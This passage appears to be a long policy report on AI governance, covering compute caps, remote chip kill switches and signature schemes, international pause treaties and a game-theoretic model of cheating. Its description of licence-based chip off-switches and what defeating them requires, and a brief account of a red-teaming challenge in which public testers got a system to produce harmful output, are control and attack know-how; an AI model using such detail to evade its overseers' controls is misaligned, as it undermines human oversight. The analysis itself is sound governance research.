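Alexander suspects that companies may stop releasing open-weight models anyway. The latest ones cost over $100 million to train, and if the cost rises to $10 billion by 2030, companies may no longer want to give them away. Plan A would make companies publish the research behind their models instead, so that anyone with enough compute could build a comparable model. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute.

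This would spread power among large companies and the countries that host them, but it would do little for people and small businesses that can download a free model today and could never afford to train one. Alexander also warns that a less idealistic government might ban open-weight models and leave out the requirement to publish research. The leading companies would then keep their methods secret and face no competition from free models.

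## Who gains power when AI chips can be switched off remotely?

Governments could enforce a compute cap from another continent, without sending inspectors, if chips stopped working whenever someone withheld permission. Whoever controlled that permission could also use it to pressure the chips' owners for any other reason. How much power this gives depends on how many parties hold the keys that grant permission, and on whether they can stop one owner's chips without stopping everyone's.

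People use "kill switch" for three different things:

- A developer's switch lets a company shut down its own model. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to have one, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.
- A state's switch lets a government disable chips that belong to others.
- A shared switch has several keyholders, and a rule determines how many of them must agree before the chips stop, or before they may keep running.

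SB 1047 would have left the off switch with the developer and covered only the copies of a model that the developer controlled. Companies that keep their models closed can already shut them down, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Requiring such a switch mostly ensures that a company can obey an order to stop, so it gives more power to whoever can give that order. A switch in the chips would work even if the company refused to stop.

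### How a chip can need permission

An "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip whose owner has hidden it, shielded it and kept it off the internet. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes chips that stop by default unless someone keeps renewing their permission to run. Engineers call this a dead man's switch. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small circuits, or security blocks, and each block would control a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data. A block works like this:

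1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so its part of the chip does nothing.
2. The block generates a long random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the number with a secret key and sends back the result as a licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits and increases the allowance.
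5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working until a new licence arrives.

The public key can only check signatures, so nobody could learn to forge a licence by taking a chip apart. An old licence can't be reused because the random number changes each time. To run the chip without permission, someone would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

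Petrie doesn't say who should authorise the chips, but mentions domestic regulators and countries that have signed an international agreement. Several parties could also share the decision. In a later version, licences might cover only particular models or approved kinds of work. A regulator could then stop a training run while letting a hospital's computing continue, but would also have much more control over what people do with their chips.

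### What exists today

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists the techniques that governments might need for a halt and grades how ready each one is. It gives its highest grade to data-centre controls, including kill switches for chips, because it identifies no technological hurdles to them. It gives its lowest grade, reserved for techniques that lack even a working prototype, to mechanisms built into the chips.

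The two kinds of switch would give power to different people. Someone has to enter the building to install a switch at a data centre, and the host government can expel a foreign team or remove its equipment. A switch inside the chip goes wherever the chip goes, so a government could switch off chips in a data centre that it can't enter or even find.

Petrie expects built-in switches to take years, because engineers have to design new chips, factories have to make them, and buyers have to replace their old ones. Leading chip designers would also have to cooperate. An earlier design of Petrie's uses security hardware that chips already contain and could be ready sooner, but a skilled attacker could defeat it more easily.

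Barnett and colleagues also compare five plans for halting dangerous AI work. All five need substantial control over computing power, and most rely on techniques that aren't ready. One plan, a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips, would not need a remote off switch, because rival countries could easily check that a few dozen factories had stopped. Nobody would gain control over chips already in use, but whoever owned the most chips when production stopped would keep that advantage. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that measures like these would greatly expand governments' authority over AI, but they expect that waiting would make much more invasive measures necessary.

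The "Compute Pause Button" sounds like a single switch but is really a system of laws, records and hardware. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose it to prevent training runs above a set amount of compute. It has three parts:

- technical controls, such as chips that need licences or a limit on computation built into the hardware
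- tracking of chips, their components and their buyers
- legal controls on exports and on how many chips factories may make.

They compare the system to income tax, where the law defines what people owe, employers withhold it from wages, and auditors check afterwards. They expect the pause would probably fail if any of the three parts were missing.

No single person could switch off the chips, but whoever sets the compute threshold would have nearly that power. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts revise the threshold as methods improve. They want regulators to be able to change it quickly, as the European Commission can change the threshold in the EU's AI Act without Parliament's full approval. If hardware automatically shut down any cluster above the threshold, an official could stop a company's training run by lowering the threshold.

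The length of each permission also matters. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention thresholds of 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster of chips. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the training limit in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. If its chips had just received permission for a week, it could still do about six times that much computing after the keyholders decided on a halt. Daily permissions would stop it within a day, but a connection failure lasting a day would also stop the chips.

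### One key

With Petrie's licences, a single keyholder can choose which users to stop. Licence requests come separately for each security block, usually through the chip's owner, so the keyholder can refuse one company and approve its rivals. On Coleman's indices, this keyholder's power to initiate a halt and power to prevent one are both 1, the maximum. The keyholder may not need to stop anyone, because a company that expects to lose the use of its chips will probably negotiate beforehand.

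A dead man's switch also lets the keyholder shut chips off by doing nothing. When the Commerce Department wanted Fable 5 offline, it had to send Anthropic an order and cite legal authority, however doubtful. If it had held the only key to Anthropic's chips, it could have let their licences expire. Anthropic would then have had to ask a court to order the government to renew them, with its computers already off. A law could require the keyholder to renew every licence unless a judge agreed otherwise, but the keyholder could still let the licences expire illegally and defend the decision in court afterwards.

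A chipmaker could hold the key instead of a government, but politicians might still have some control over it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November and that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied it directly. A president who can sway a chipmaker's board like that might also influence how the company uses its key.

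Nvidia opposes building a remote off switch into its chips, which it called "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure in an August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company noted that hospital scanners and air-traffic radar use its chips, and compared the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip that gave the government a way to read protected messages. Security researchers found fundamental flaws in that chip.

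The Clipper Chip is only a partial parallel. It was meant to let the government read people's messages, whereas Petrie's main design only stops the chip from working and stores no secret that a thief could extract. But Petrie admits that faults in the security blocks could stop legitimate users' chips. Nvidia's concern about a single point of failure also applies to the key. Someone who stole the only key could keep forbidden chips running, and destroying every copy could stop every chip that depends on it.

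Nvidia also has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers won't want chips that the US government can turn off. China's regulator summoned the company in 2025 over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Suspicion alone was enough to cause trouble for Nvidia, which denied that its chips had kill switches.

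### What Congress is considering

Congress has concentrated on finding chips rather than switching them off. The Chip Security Act is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced American chips to China and other rivals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December the relevant congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with bills to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The Act wasn't yet law, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century.

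The *Chip Security Act* would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The 2025 text (US House of Representatives, 2025) also gave Commerce a year to assess whether chips needed any further security mechanisms, and that assessment might cover an off switch. But the main requirement in an August 2025 version (US House of Representatives, 2025) was a mechanism "that permits location verification".

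Tracking chips makes them easier to stop, because officials have to know where the chips are before they can send anyone to shut them down. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even location checks could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. A remote off switch would be riskier, since an attacker who took control of it could shut those systems down.

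Eastland reports that an industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. But on 30 November, Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its own verification tool, Fleet Intelligence. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. It reads data from the servers and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia therefore learns where its customers' chips are, but it can't use the tool to stop the chips because the tool only reads data.

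### A switch for each rival

In *AI 2040*, either the United States or China could halt the AI chips in data centres at any time. According to Astral Codex Ten, they would eventually do this through cryptographic software, and would use cruder switches until the software was ready.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wants the agreement to make progress reversible. If the agreement broke down, each country would lose the computing power it had added since signing. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of an interview with him, describes two ways to arrange this. Each country could control a kill switch on the other's new chips, or the countries could build their new data centres abroad, for instance American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The rival could then destroy them without bloodshed or a world war. The host countries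 would also gain some power, since they could cut off a data centre's electricity.

People call this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear threat of mutually assured destruction. A country that attacked its rival's chips would expect to lose its own. The amount at stake would grow as both countries built more data centres. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If both countries' computing power grew at that rate, nine-tenths of it would be new, and therefore at risk, two years after the deal.

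Each country can start a halt alone, so its power to initiate one is 1. Its power to prevent one is 1/3, because its decision matters in only one of the three cases that lead to a halt, the one where it acts alone. It can't stop the other country from using its own switch. If the switches only paused the chips, both countries would have to agree before work could resume, but if they destroyed the chips, the halt would last until new ones were built.

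A critic objects that the plan details how each country could cripple the other's computing but includes no way to settle a dispute before it came to that. Kokotajlo replies that the group debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better arrangement if someone proposed a workable one. He thinks open research and the mutual threat would be a significant improvement on the present, even if countries had to improvise a response to each dispute.

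The critic also warned that governments could use the switch for purposes unrelated to AI safety. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain an advantage over America from a halt that hurt both. Chinese officials might fear that an unstable American president would trigger a halt for no good reason.

There would also be no clear signal that a halt was justified. Nuclear powers have radar that can detect a missile launch, and each knows that the other has it. Evidence of dangerous AI would more likely come from experts who disagreed with one another. A government whose chips shut down might not know whether its rival had found a real danger or wanted an advantage.

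Kokotajlo's reply came before these two objections and doesn't answer them. The threat of retaliation gives some protection, but less against small abuses than large ones. If the switch only paused the chips, a government might turn off its rival's chips for two days during a trade dispute, and the rival might decide retaliating would make things worse. Permanently destroying the chips is a less plausible threat in a trade dispute, but a government that did so after misreading the evidence could never undo it.

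### Three signatures for everyone

In his post *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a switch that its controllers couldn't use to target anyone in particular. He would rather make people legally liable for the harm their AI does, and would add the switch only if convinced that liability wasn't enough.

Buterin wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Under his proposal, industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it run only with three new signatures each week, all from major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. Laptops and other consumer devices would be exempt, and he expects the nuisance of going online every week for a signature to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to them.

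Buterin's signatures would work on every device, unlike Petrie's licences, which each work for only one security block. The three bodies couldn't authorise one company's chips without producing signatures that every other company could use. They might still agree to give the signatures secretly to a favoured army. To prevent this, the chips could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, where anyone could copy them.

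Buterin expects governments to exempt their own militaries from any AI safety rules by default, and thinks exemptions would be harder to make with a technical switch than with a legal order. He rejects a proposal by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner for the United States to race to a decisive lead and then force China to limit its computing. If limits are necessary, Buterin wants them to apply to everyone equally.

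The table compares these arrangements with a variant of Buterin's in which two signatures are enough.

| Arrangement | What halts the chips | Each holder's power to initiate | Each holder's power to prevent | Can holders single out a user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key | The holder refuses | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| *AI 2040* | Either country acts | 1 | 1/3 | Each can target the other, at the risk of retaliation |
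| Three of three signatures | Any body refuses | 1 | 1/7 | No |
| Two of three signatures | Two bodies refuse | 1/2 | 1/2 | No |

Under Buterin's rule, any one of the three bodies could stop the world's industrial AI chips by refusing to sign, and could keep them off because restarting them takes all three signatures. A mistake or a cyberattack could also stop them. If each body independently had a 1% chance of failing to sign in any week, the chance of at least one unplanned halt in a year would be about 79%. If two signatures were enough, that chance would be about 1.5%, but a body that saw a real danger would have to persuade another before it could stop the chips.

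An all-or-nothing switch prevents the simplest kind of coercion, in which an official turns off the chips of a company they dislike and leaves its rivals' chips running. However, a body could still refuse to sign until a particular government gave it something. This threat would be harder to use than one against a single company because it would anger everyone else. It would be more tempting for a body close to a country that used little AI, because a halt would harm that country less.

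The three bodies also couldn't use the switch for small problems. After the attack on Hugging Face, they could have halted OpenAI's training only by halting everyone else's, along with medical research and any hospital service that ran on the same kind of chips, so they would probably have done nothing. For the same reason, they couldn't use the switch to enforce a licence or a cap against one company.

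The halt would also be incomplete, because chips made before manufacturers started to include the switch could keep running. If the world's computing power had grown tenfold since then, stopping all the new chips would cut the total by 90%. A 99% cut would require hundredfold growth. Countries with their own chip factories might also secretly make chips without the switch, so Buterin would have inspectors check hardware at random. He calls the scheme a stopgap because he thinks that what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

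A less drastic design might combine Buterin's universal signatures with Petrie's usage allowance. Each week the three bodies could sign the same allowance for every chip, such as half its normal number of operations. They could then slow AI development without shutting off the chips hospitals use or choosing between companies, and each owner could decide which work to keep. The company with the most chips would still have the most computing power, though, and could use its whole allowance for research.

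## Who decides in an international pause, and who can end it?

Even if several countries could switch off each other's chips, they would still have to agree on when to do it, whom the rules bind, and how work could start again. One proposal would leave these decisions to two governments that can veto each other, another to whichever countries have the most bargaining power, and a third to a network of technical institutes.

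### Two governments with a veto each

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with today's methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a treaty that could halt frontier development for decades. It limits training as follows:

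- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval in advance.
- Anyone may carry out a smaller run without asking.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

Some companies already train models with more computation than the top limit allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Owners would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, so a secret training run of 10^24 FLOP on them would take about two years.

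An Executive Council would govern the treaty. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree before the council could act. The council would appoint a director-general to run a technical body, and either government could veto that body's decisions. On Coleman's indices, each government's power to prevent action is 1 and its power to initiate action is 1/3.

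The ban on large runs has no end date, so either government can keep it in force by refusing to relax it. In an emergency, the director-general can tighten a limit immediately, but either government can make the change lapse after 30 days by withholding its approval.

The two governments would also have power over research in other countries. Before a university in Brazil could start a run of 10^23 FLOP, on-site inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to approve it in writing. Other members could suggest changes to the treaty, but the Council could ignore them, and any amendment that the two governments agreed on would take effect. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, probably wouldn't even be a formal member. Scher and colleagues would like Taiwan to accept the rules through a separate arrangement, as it already does for nuclear inspections.

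The Council could admit more countries, but each would get a veto. Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can respond quickly.

The vetoes also protect the two governments from scrutiny. If China suspected a secret data centre in Nevada, it could ask for a challenge inspection, but the Council would have to approve it unanimously, so the United States could block it. China would then have to rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to use their intelligence services anyway, and propose that the technical body share everything it learns with both countries.

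As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The Council would review the action afterwards, but if the United States or China had taken it, that government could presumably veto a finding against itself.

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse centralised computing, monitored training and lists of researchers for authoritarian purposes. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. American and Chinese officials could interview such people about their work, and could place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. They think an unrestrained race would carry a much greater risk of authoritarian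 rule.

### Bargaining in the open

Plan A is less formal. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for the plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Gan's summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. During the pause, companies train only in audited data centres.

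*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted online, quotes a passage from the scenario in which leaders "bargain and threaten" until President Xi agrees to ban a type of training if the United States does too. Regulators then work out the details. Eventually, every country bans the practices that a majority of nations consider unsafe. Each nation is weighted by its "bargaining clout", and there is no council with fixed votes.

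Nobody can calculate a country's voting power under this rule, because the weights are unwritten. They would presumably depend on a country's chips, economy and armed forces, and change with them. A small country might have to obey a ban it had almost no part in making.

The critique mainly objects that the deal only makes AI development visible, while stopping it would still depend on force. Each government would know what its rival was training, but could stop it only by threatening something the rival feared more than a halt. According to the critique, the project might accept this description. Kokotajlo replied to a similar complaint, about the threat to destroy each other's chips, that he would welcome a better arrangement if someone could find a workable one.

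The objection also applies to the MIRI draft, though less strongly. Under that draft, a country accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, after which the Council can investigate. This could clear up a misunderstanding. But if the United States and China understand each other and still disagree, the Council can't act, and the two countries must again rely on threats.

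Written rules matter more to everyone else. A company in India could read the MIRI draft and see that it may not exceed 10^24 FLOP. Under Plan A, the company would have to wait for the great powers to finish bargaining before it knew its limit, and that limit could change the following year.

### A network of institutes

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes giving the decision to specialists. Under its treaty, developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. The pause is conditional, so a company that passed its audits could keep training bigger models.

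The choice of institutes affects whether China would accept their judgments. In early 2025, Scholefield and colleagues listed safety institutes or similar bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but none in China. China would have little reason to let those seven judge its models. If it joined with its own institute, its government would presumably want a way to stop the others from halting Chinese companies while American ones continued.

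The institutes would also have to decide what to do when tests were inconclusive, which would probably happen often. The UK institute has said that evaluations can't currently certify a model as safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe two views about who should bear the burden of proof. The researcher Righetti wants tests that would clearly convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts make biological weapons. Miotti and Wasil, who have proposed their own treaty, want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. The institutes would have much more power if companies had to prove safety, because inconclusive tests would then keep a company paused, instead of letting it continue as they would if the institutes had to prove danger.

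The specialists also disagree on where to set a threshold. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference.

| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The United States and China, each with a veto | Nations, weighted by bargaining power | A network of safety institutes |
| Who is bound | All members, and outsiders by force if necessary | Every country | Developers above a compute threshold |
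| Who may carry on | Users of existing models, and anyone training below 10^22 FLOP | Users of existing models, and developers whose practices aren't banned | Developers below the threshold or with acceptable audits |
| Who can end the pause | The United States and China together | Mainly the United States and China, by bargaining | The institutes, by finding the risk acceptable |

### Who may see the secrets?

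Rival countries can agree to stop more easily than they can agree on who may resume. An inspector can check that a data centre is idle without learning much about AI. Approving a new model is harder because, as Carlsmith points out, rivals have no neutral assessor they trust with their methods.

The MIRI draft mostly avoids the problem during the pause, because nobody has to approve frontier models when they are all forbidden. Medium-sized runs still need approval, and the developer has to show the inspectors all its code and training data. The inspectors can't take data or storage devices with them, but they can remember what they saw. The draft would also allow only methods on an approved list in these runs, so an American company would have fewer secrets to lose to a Chinese inspector. The problem would return in full once the countries wanted to build stronger models again.

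Plan A would avoid the problem by having companies publish their research, though this would also help anyone who wants to build AI in secret. In the online discussion of the scenario, one critic proposed instead that researchers need security clearances, that nobody be allowed to publish advanced methods, and that American and Chinese officials be constantly present in each other's labs. Another commenter replied that both governments would then learn of any very efficient method and could each use it secretly. A co-author of the plan added that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and the companies' safety cases.

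Under the conditional treaty, each country's institute could assess its own companies and tell the others only the result. This would protect secrets, but China would have to trust an American institute's word that an American model was safe, and vice versa.

If none of these arrangements is acceptable, Carlsmith's argument leads towards either one shared project or one dominant country. Miotti and Wasil propose a shared project called the Multinational AGI Consortium, which alone could train models above 10^24 FLOP. Bilge would reserve training runs above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and cap the laboratory's own runs at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

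Such a project would control both the pause and the AI. But Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks it could balance safety and progress better than competing companies do, and might make AI development more democratic. He also warns that a successful project could become powerful compared with any single member state, so governments may not want to create it. And if a pause could end only once a particular country had joined the project, that country could prolong the pause by staying out.

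A dominant country can end a pause without anyone else's approval. If the United States were strong enough to make China pause, it could assess its own models and resume whenever it liked. This would keep American secrets safe, but China would have no say in how long it had to wait.

### Raising the limit by stages

A pause can end gradually. Finke imagines a limit on training compute that rises each time the members' conditions are met, until it no longer restricts anyone. Whoever sets those conditions would control the pace of AI development for years.

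Earlier treaties offer little guidance on how to end a pause. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly covered how a country could leave early.

The conditions for easing a pause are hard to write because people will try to manipulate them. Companies that want to resume will do whatever satisfies the wording, whether or not it makes AI safer. If the pause eases only after a period without serious AI incidents, someone who opposes resuming could cause an incident to prolong it. A council of experts could use its judgement instead, but it might be more or less cautious than the governments it advises.

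Even a careful test can produce the wrong result. Finke describes an experiment in which Zou and colleagues paid people to look for inputs that would make an AI system produce harmful output. After about 3,000 hours, no tester had succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had made its limit depend on such a test, whoever chose between the closed and open versions would have decided whether the limit was raised.

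Finke therefore wouldn't set the conditions at the start. He recommends this sequence:

1. The members limit training compute for five years and set up an organisation to study what would make further development safe.
2. The organisation proposes conditions that cover AI escaping human control, catastrophic misuse and harm to society.
3. If the members accept the conditions, they raise the limit as the conditions are met.
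4. If they can't agree after five years, they either extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

The organisation can propose conditions but can't impose them. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO sign, which would make 33 countries. If they all had to agree to an extension, any one of them could end the pause after five years. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could decide instead, which would make the pause less likely to collapse but give the other signatories less influence.

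Each proposal's rules for leaving early show whom it is meant to protect. Finke would let a country withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events made the agreement dangerous for it. He chose four months because that is roughly how quickly a company has completed a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead.

The MIRI draft protects the remaining members by preventing a country that leaves from resuming frontier development. The departing country must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. After it leaves, other members may still attack its data centres if they think it is building superintelligence. The United States and China seem unlikely to give up their chip industries in order to leave, so in practice this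 rule would probably bind only weaker countries.

### How long each side has to respond

A country can also end a pause by secretly breaking it. Its rival then has to find out and restart its own work before losing its lead. Gan, an economist, has modelled how much time the rival would have.

In his model, a follower advances through its own research, at speed *a*, and by learning from the leader, which closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month. If the leader stops and the follower's own research continues at a steady speed, the follower catches up after:

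Months to catch up = (1/*δ*) × ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)

The follower learns less from the leader as the gap closes, so it needs longer to catch up than the size of the lead suggests. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's figures, in which a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. In his full model, this implies that the follower initially gets about 81% of its progress from the leader. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would catch up in six months.

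Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, even while both countries obey the pause. A country that starts to cheat later therefore has more chips to cheat with, and its rival has less time to respond. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two. Because the follower's models don't improve while it obeys the pause, the leader's lead looks just as secure from outside.

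Inspections can make up for the lost time, but only if the countries are willing to pay for them. In Gan's example, a country values cooperation at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1. From these he works out two limits on the monthly rate at which inspectors would detect cheating:

- To deter cheating, the rate must be at least ln[(3.2 − 1)/(2.5 − 1)], or about 0.383, divided by the months the rival has to respond.
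- To be worth paying for, it can be at most (2.5 − 1)/27, or about 0.056, because inspections cost 27 for each unit of the rate and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing.

Inspections can deter cheating and still leave each country better off than it would be without the agreement only while the rival has at least 6.9 months to respond. In the example, the response time falls below that threshold 18.9 months into the pause.

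The date depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research | Never |

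Gan says these values are illustrations, not estimates. Nobody knows how much the Chinese government would give up to avoid a race, so the table can't predict how long a treaty would last. It does show why a pause may be harder for two countries to keep when neither has a clear lead, because neither would then have long to react if the other cheated.

The model also includes falling behind during the pause as a serious loss in itself. In Gan's main example, a leader that never noticed the cheating would restart on schedule after three years and still reach the final level of capability first. A government that cared only about who finished first would be less concerned about being overtaken for a while.

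The threat to restart deters cheating only if the rival believes it. When Gan assumes the AI Futures Project's 75% risk of catastrophe from full-speed development, the leader would rather let its rival pull ahead than join a race that might kill everyone. Its threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. A government might therefore be easier to cheat if it had fully convinced its rival that it considers AI extremely dangerous.

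Plan A's pause lasts five years, far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. The plan also has both countries build many more chips, which in Gan's model steadily shortens the time to respond. The plan addresses this by letting each country destroy the other's new chips, so a cheater would lose much of the compute it was counting on. A moratorium on making AI chips would also help, because the time to respond wouldn't shrink if compute didn't grow.

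### A pause without an end

In the 2023 debate about pausing AI, Matthew Barnett argued that an indefinite pause would need something like a world government. The numbers in the MIRI draft make this a serious worry. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, inspectors who started with groups of more than 16 H100s would have to monitor every H100 after about two and a half years, and ordinary computers a few years after that.

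Scher and colleagues would try to prevent this by restricting AI research itself. But an inventive researcher working alone is much harder to find than a data centre. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a single breakthrough can equal years of ordinary progress, and cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

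They also reply that the treaty would centralise only a few functions. The United States and China would each use their own inspectors and intelligence services, and the treaty would need no world army or parliament. This answers the literal claim about a world government, but it is less reassuring to the other 190 or so countries. Two governments could decide what everyone may train, and could use force against anyone who refused, which for this one technology would be close to what Barnett feared.

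The AI Futures Project avoids the argument by not asking for a permanent pause. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project argues that people can slow the development of superintelligence but can't prevent it. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says the project expects a permanent pause to collapse within years or decades, perhaps during a worse international crisis. It also says the risk of a successful secret project grows the longer the pause lasts. Still, one of the plan's authors wrote in the online discussion that a long pause was a serious option and might be better than Plan A.

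A commenter in the same discussion suggested a compromise in which research continues but the supply of chips is severely restricted. He thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would require much less power over individuals, because governments would need to control a small number of chip factories instead of thousands of researchers. It would fail if somebody found a method that needed very few chips.

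### Unequal duties

Countries have tried before to control a dangerous technology that only some of them had. In 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining. Under the plan, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working.

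The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the Americans kept their weapons and decided whether the controls were good enough. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

An AI pause would raise the question of who gives something up first. Suppose the United States proposed a shared project and promised to hand over its best models once inspections had started. China would have to trust the United States to decide when the inspections were adequate. A treaty could reduce this problem by having both countries act at the same time, in small steps that are easy to check.

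The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, even though it is openly unequal. Five countries may keep nuclear weapons, and all other members promise never to acquire them. In return, those members get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties by Scher and colleagues' count, and international inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities.

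India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, reversed the decision before it took effect, and left in 2003, though many members don't recognise its departure. Finke also points to a newer treaty that bans nuclear weapons altogether, but none of its 95 signatories has any.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. This gave the members without nuclear weapons some power, because they could threaten to let the treaty expire if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. They lost that power in 1995, when the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

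The MIRI draft would create a similar inequality between countries with and without advanced models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Their owners could keep using them, but a country without one could not train its own while the limit was in force. That country could download an older open-weight model or rent access to a better one, but the owner of the rented model could cut off access.

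It would also be harder to persuade countries to accept an unequal treaty on AI than one on nuclear weapons, because a country can go without nuclear weapons for decades and still grow rich. If AI becomes as important to the economy as its developers expect, a country with worse models would fall further behind every year, and would probably want a guaranteed supply of AI services before it signed.

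### Where the talks stand

The United States and China are not close to any of these agreements. In June, Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries. In July, Sheehan (2026) argued in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* for "AI safety in parallel", which he presented as modest but vital. As the name suggests, this would mean two national efforts rather than a joint authority that could order either country to stop.

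After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese government called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The governments planned another exchange by November. Neither the channel nor the talks limit what either country may train or give either government a veto over the other.

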